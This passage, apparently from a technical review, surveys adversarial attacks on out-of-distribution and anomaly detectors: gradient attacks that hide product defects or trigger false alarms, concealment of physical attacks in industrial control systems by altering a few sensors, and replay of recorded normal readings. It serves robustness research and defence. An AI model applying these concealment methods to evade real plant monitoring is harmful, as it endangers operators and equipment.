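With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution data, AROS had an AUROC of 80.1% under attack, compared with 37.8% for the best earlier method. With the two data sets swapped, the figures were 67.0% and 29.0%. Mirzaei and Mathis attacked both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, using 1,000 steps of PGD on the detection score, AutoAttack and an adaptive version of AutoAttack. The improvement is large, but results for neural ODEs warrant caution because the apparent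 gain of the neural ODE classifier on RobustBench did not hold against transferred examples. Examples transferred from AROS's own feature network are therefore a better test than more PGD steps.

### Flattening the training loss

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, locate the problem in training itself. Adversarial pictures make the loss change sharply with the network's parameters, so training settles in a poor place and the features do not separate familiar from foreign pictures well. Their method, SaGD, uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

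min_θ max_{‖v‖ ≤ ρ} L(θ + v)

This is the same min-max problem as in adversarial training, except that the perturbation v applies to the parameters as well as the images. SaGD also maps the features onto two curved spaces. On a sphere, it pulls each image towards a central point for its class and pushes these points apart. It places a second copy of the features in a hyperbolic space, which has room for branching categories. Like AROS, SaGD does not use a large collection of out-of-distribution images.

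Li and colleagues report that SaGD improved on ATD's AUROC by 7.47% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and by 10.18% with CIFAR-100. These are averages over six conditions, one without an attack and five with different attacks. The average gain could be large even if SaGD improved little on ATD against the strongest attack. The lowest of the five attacked results matters more than the average because an attacker can choose the most effective method.

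### Which results are comparable

The table sets out the main results for CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. All the attacks aim at the detector's score.

| Defence | Foreign data | Budget | Side attacked | Attack | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET, original test | Noise | 0.3 | Foreign | PGD, 200 steps | 100% | 99.9% |
| ACET, retrained | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | Foreign | Adapted, several starts | 90.7% | 74.5% |
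| GOOD-80 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | Foreign | Adapted, several starts | 85.6% | 48.2% |
| ALOE, original test | Six sets | 1/255 | Both | PGD, 10 steps | 98.3% | 91.3% |
| ALOE, retrained | Eight sets | 8/255 | Both | PGD, 10 steps | 84.3% | 28.7% |
| ATD | Eight sets | 8/255 | Both | AutoAttack | 94.3% | 68.8% |
| AROS | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Both | PGD, 1,000 steps | – | 80.1% |

The retrained ACET can be compared with GOOD-80 because Bitterwolf and colleagues tested both under the same conditions. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested the retrained ALOE and ATD on the same data with the same budget, attacking both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. They used a stronger attack on ATD, however, so the table if anything understates ATD's lead. AROS's 80.1% should be compared with the 37.8% from its own study, not with ATD's 68.8%, because the latter is an average that includes easier out-of-distribution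 images, such as handwritten digits. The highest scores under attack, for ACET on noise and ALOE with a budget of 1/255, come from the easiest tests.

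## Attacks on anomaly detectors trained on normal data

An anomaly detector models only normal data and flags whatever departs from it. The data may be pictures of products, medical scans or readings from a plant's sensors. Out-of-distribution detectors usually take their scores or features from a classifier trained on labelled classes, but a factory looking for faulty parts often has no classes to train on and hardly any pictures of defects. It can train an anomaly detector instead.

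An attacker can again follow the gradient of the anomaly score s(x), either down to hide a defect or up to cause a false alarm. But the designer has no real defects to use in adversarial training.

### Three scores and their gradients

An autoencoder compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. If it has learned from normal data only, it should rebuild normal inputs well and unusual ones badly. The score is the reconstruction error:

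s(x) = ‖x − d(e(x))‖²

Here e is the encoder, which computes the code, and d is the decoder, which rebuilds the input. The gradient runs through both networks, so an attacker can lower the error either by making the input more normal or by shifting the code so that the reconstruction fits the unusual input better.

Deep SVDD, which Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018, has no decoder. Its network φ computes features, and training pulls the features of normal inputs towards a fixed centre c:

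s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

The gradient of the score with respect to the features is 2(φ(x) − c), which points directly away from the centre c. Backpropagation through φ then gives the change to each pixel that brings the features closer to c. If a defective part's two features differ from the centre by 3 and 4, the score is 3² + 4² = 25. Halving both differences lowers it to 6.25.

PatchCore, from 2021, divides pictures into patches and stores the features of normal patches, which it gets from a pretrained network. Each patch of a new picture, with features p, gets a score based on its distance to the nearest stored patch m:

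s(p) = min_m ‖p − m‖

The gradient of a patch p's score points from the nearest stored patch towards p, and it changes direction abruptly when a different stored patch becomes the nearest. The patch scores form a map of where a defect might be, and the highest ones determine the score of the whole picture. An attacker can therefore cause a false alarm by raising the scores of a few patches, but has to lower every high score to hide a defect.

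### An autoencoder attacked in both directions

Suppose three measurements of a part, x₁, x₂ and x₃, are always equal when the part is normal. An autoencoder computes the code z = 3x₁ − x₂ − x₃ and reconstructs the measurements as (z, z, z). It reconstructs every normal part perfectly, because if all three measurements equal t, then z = 3t − t − t = t.

A defective part measures 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. Its code is 0.8 and its error is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.30. The gradient of the error is (4.4, −1.8, −2.6), so an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.05 lowers the first measurement and raises the other two. The code falls to 0.55 and the error to 0.08. The second and third measurements still differ by 0.4, so the part looks no more normal in that respect. The error fell mainly because the new code fits the measurements better.

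The same attacker can make a normal part look defective. The gradient is zero at a perfect reconstruction, so the attack needs a random start, but it can then raise the error from 0 to 0.22. The last column of the table gives the error for the best possible code, which in this example is the average of the three measurements.

| Part | Measurements | Autoencoder's error | Error with the best code |
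|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal, attacked | 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.007 |
| Defective | 0.60, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.087 |
| Defective, attacked | 0.55, 0.75, 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.080 |

With a threshold of 0.15, the ordinary autoencoder accepts the attacked defective part and flags the attacked normal one. With the best code and a threshold of 0.03, the detector classifies all four inputs correctly. An attacker who directly targets the error computed with the best code can lower the defective part's score only to 0.047, which is still above the threshold.

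Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*, describe a defence called the approximate projection autoencoder (APAE). APAE combines two defences, one of which adjusts the encoder's code to improve the reconstruction. They worked with sensor data from a real testbed of computer-controlled physical equipment. The anomalies were periods of deliberate physical attack, which an adversary would try to disguise as normal by altering the readings.

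If the adjustment always found the best code, the square root of the error would be the distance from the input to the nearest point the decoder can produce. By the triangle inequality, an attacker cannot change that distance by more than the L2 norm of the perturbation. A real decoder is nonlinear, so the search may stop at a worse code, and then this bound no longer applies to the error. The adjustment also improves the reconstruction of defects, as the fall from 0.30 to 0.087 shows, so it helps only if the reconstruction of normal inputs improves enough to allow a lower threshold.

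An attacker can cause false alarms to make operators stop trusting the detector. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) calculates the alarm load for a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% means about 29. An attacker who pushed one normal reading in 20 over the threshold would cause 144 a day. If operators then raised the threshold or ignored the alarms, a real fault could go unnoticed without any further tampering. Blakely did not test how operators respond.

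### Training on invented defects

Adversarial training on normal pictures alone gives a detector no examples of attacks that hide defects. In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) first tried to harden existing detectors and then built their own. They attacked the anomaly score with 1,000 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, raising it for normal pictures and lowering it for defective ones. The table gives the AUROC before and after the attack. MVTec AD and VisA contain product photographs, and BraTS2021 contains brain scans. GLASS is trained with synthetic defects, and RODEO is an earlier defence that combines synthetic anomalies with adversarial training.

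| Detector | MVTec AD | VisA | BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 99.1% → 3.9% | 95.1% → 1.7% | 91.6% → 6.3% |
| PatchCore, adversarially trained | 92.3% → 14.3% | 88.4% → 10.8% | 88.6% → 16.1% |
| GLASS | 99.9% → 6.7% | 98.8% → 7.2% | 95.7% → 7.2% |
| GLASS, adversarially trained | 84.2% → 26.7% | 83.5% → 19.9% | 83.7% → 20.1% |
| RODEO | 61.5% → 4.9% | 63.1% → 3.8% | 89.1% → 64.7% |
| PatchGuard | 88.1% → 71.1% | 88.5% → 74.3% | 94.3% → 81.0% |

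Under attack, detectors that were almost perfect on unaltered pictures rated the normal picture as more anomalous in nearly every pair of one normal and one anomalous picture. As with out-of-distribution detectors, attacking both normal and anomalous pictures is a harsher test than attacking only one group.

PatchGuard creates a defect in each normal training image. It uses a pretrained classifier to find a region that probably belongs to the object and places a rotated rectangle there, with sides between 5% and 30% of the image's width and height. It then distorts only the contents of the rectangle. Because the exact location of the defect is known, PatchGuard can train a vision transformer to score each patch and can attack both the normal and the distorted images during training.

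An extra term in the loss encourages each patch to draw information from more of the other patches. Nafez and colleagues support this term with a theoretical argument, but their inequality gives only an upper bound on the change an attacker needs, so it cannot prove that the attacker needs a large one. Their experiments are better evidence. On MVTec AD, the AUROC under attack was 60.7% without the term and 71.1% with it. Without adversarial training it was only 12.9%, so most of the robustness comes from training on attacked images. The strongest of the other attacks they tried lowered the AUROC from 71.1% to 69.2%.

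In *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) also create artificial defects by cutting, rotating, blurring or otherwise damaging whole normal pictures. Some damaged pictures may still look normal, so their method, COBRA, discards any whose features are too typical of normal data.

COBRA then uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give two versions of the same picture similar features and different pictures dissimilar ones. The usual form also pushes the features of two normal pictures apart, which makes the boundary between normal and defective less clear. COBRA therefore gives extra weight to separating each normal picture from its own damaged copy. During training, an attack is designed to bring the features of the normal picture and its damaged copy together and to pull those of two versions of the same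 picture apart.

A later study retested COBRA against a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 2/255. COBRA's AUROC fell from 89.1% to 75.1% on MVTec AD and from 75.2% to 73.8% on VisA. These figures are not comparable with PatchGuard's because the budget was a quarter as large.

### Detection from a few reference pictures

PatchGuard and COBRA need a full set of normal training pictures. A later paper, *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2026; first released in 2025), examines detectors that need between one and eight. The detectors use DINOv2, a large vision network pretrained on unlabelled pictures, without retraining it. DINOv2 computes 384 features for each of a picture's 1,024 patches, and the detector scores each patch by its distance to the nearest patch in the reference pictures. The picture's score is the average of the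 highest 1% of patch scores, or about ten patches.

Khan and Krawczyk considered the gradient of the nearest-neighbour distance too unstable for a standard attack, because the nearest reference patch keeps changing. They trained a small network, the DistanceProbe, to predict this distance from a patch's features, using 50 normal images outside the reference set. The attack then follows the DistanceProbe's gradient back through DINOv2 to the pixels. It raises the average predicted distance of normal patches and lowers that of defective ones, so the attacker must know where the defect is. The attack takes 20 PGD steps at a budget of 8/255.

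The defence has two parts:

- PatchShift scores the original picture and seven randomly shifted copies, moved by up to seven pixels, and takes the median score at each position. The attack fits its changes to DINOv2's grid of 14-pixel patches, and shifting the picture breaks that fit.
- FeaturePurifier is a small network that learns to turn the features of noisy or attacked reference pictures back into those of the originals.

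The next table gives results with four reference pictures. PRO (per-region overlap) measures how well the detector's map covers each defective region. Khan and Krawczyk prefer it to pixel-level AUROC because at least 97% of the pixels are normal. MPDD is a dataset of pictures of metal parts. The adaptive attack includes both parts of the defence in its gradient and averages over random shifts.

| Measure and condition | MVTec AD | VisA | MPDD |
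|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, no attack | 97.5% | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| AUROC, attacked | 25.8% | 24.9% | 32.1% |
| AUROC, attacked, with defence | 76.2% | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| AUROC, adaptive attack, with defence | 67.1% | 62.5% | 55.4% |
| PRO, no attack | 92.4% | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| PRO, attacked | 11.3% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| PRO, attacked, with defence | 64.4% | 72.1% | 59.2% |
| PRO, adaptive attack, with defence | 64.9% | 79.1% | 52.1% |

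The gains of about 27 and 51 points given in the study's abstract are the smallest across the three collections. The defence hardly changed the AUROC on unaltered pictures, but it lowered the PRO on MPDD from 90.5% to 84.4%, more than the 3% maximum given in the abstract. Using more reference pictures raised the AUROC under attack on MVTec AD from 65.1% with one picture to 82.6% with eight. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between products. With one reference picture, the defended detector reached 99.7% under attack on leather, but 32.9% on hazelnuts and 27.0% on screws.

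Khan and Krawczyk conclude that the adaptive test rules out gradient masking. On VisA, however, the adaptive attack did less damage than an attack designed without regard to the defence, so it was not the strongest possible attack.

The attack's objective is also better suited to disrupting localisation than to hiding a defect altogether. In a defective picture, it raises the scores of the normal patches, and the picture may still be flagged if some of these end up among the highest 1%. An attacker who wanted the part to pass inspection would lower the score of every patch. Nafez and colleagues had already reduced the AUROC of PatchCore, which also uses nearest neighbours, to 3.9%. Their different feature network and 1,000 steps may explain part of the gap, but the 25.8% is unlikely to be the worst an attacker could achieve.

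FeaturePurifier trains only on attacks that make normal patches look defective, because all its reference pictures are normal. The AUROC combines both directions of attack, so it does not show how well the defence works against attacks that hide defects.

In Khan and Krawczyk's comparison, their few-shot detector scores 76.2% on MVTec AD under attack, against 68.3% for PatchGuard. The adaptive attack lowers their detector's score to 67.1%, which removes the lead. PatchGuard does better on VisA (75.8%) and MPDD (70.6%). Their detector's main advantage is that it needs only four normal images.

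They also report an attacked AUROC of 93.6% on MVTec AD, but under an L2 budget of only 64/255. A full L∞ step of 8/255 on an image of 448 by 448 pixels has an L2 norm of about 24, almost 100 times that budget.

### When the attacker controls only some inputs

All these image attacks assume that the attacker can set every pixel the detector receives from the camera. In an industrial plant, an attacker may control only a few sensors, and the other readings still show what the equipment is doing. But the attacker doesn't have to keep each change too small to see, because nobody judges a pressure reading by eye.

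*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2020) tests whether an attacker can hide anomalies by altering the readings of only a few sensors. On data from a water distribution testbed, altering 4 of 82 sensors reduced the share of anomalies the detector caught from 68% to 12%. A black-box version, which uses an autoencoder to turn anomalous readings into normal-looking ones, also worked against detectors of other designs. The attacks also ran in real time on a physical testbed. An attacker therefore does not need to control every input, though a testbed is smaller and simpler than most working plants.

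### A simulator and a sodium plant

Blakely compared 11 detectors on data from the Tennessee Eastman simulator of a chemical plant (53 channels) and a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium (143 channels). Blakely designed disturbances around a threat model, scaled them to each channel's usual range and added them to recorded data from normal operation. Blakely did not compute them from any detector's gradient or adjust them in response to its score, so the results don't measure resistance to the attacks described above.

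The next table shows the seven disturbances that Blakely could apply to both processes, at the second of four severity levels. Changes at this level often lie far from normal operation but would not trigger a simple alarm. Each figure is the share of altered readings that the best detector in a group flagged, with false alarms limited to 0.1%. The classical group includes principal component analysis (PCA), which measures how far a reading lies from a flat surface fitted to normal data. The neural group consists of an autoencoder and a network that forecasts the next readings.

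| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Small changes like an operator's | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Related readings moved together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Sensor precision degraded | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
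| Earlier readings replayed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The neural group's detection rate for sensor drift fell from 1.00 on the simulator to 0.10 at the plant, while the best classical detectors kept a rate of 1.00 on five of the six disturbances they had caught. Comparing best results favors the classical group, because it has four detectors and the neural group has two. The simulated process and the plant also differ in other ways, so Blakely does not attribute the drop to simulation itself.

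The detectors' ranking carried over from one process to the other somewhat better than their detection rates did. At the 0.1% limit, the rank correlation between the two processes (Kendall's tau) was 0.54, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Because there were so few detectors and disturbances, Blakely claims only a positive association, not a statistically significant one.

A detector with a high AUROC could still miss most altered readings at this alarm limit. When a disturbance froze the plant's sensors at unusual values, the autoencoder had an AUROC of 96.5%, yet at the second severity level neither neural detector flagged more than 10% of the altered readings. The change-point detector, a classical method that looks for sudden changes, did worse than chance on this disturbance because a frozen sensor varies less than a healthy one. PCA, which compares the values themselves,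 separated the frozen readings perfectly.

In a replay attack, the attacker records readings during normal operation and plays them back later, so the detector receives real normal data. Replay defeated every group on both processes without using gradients.
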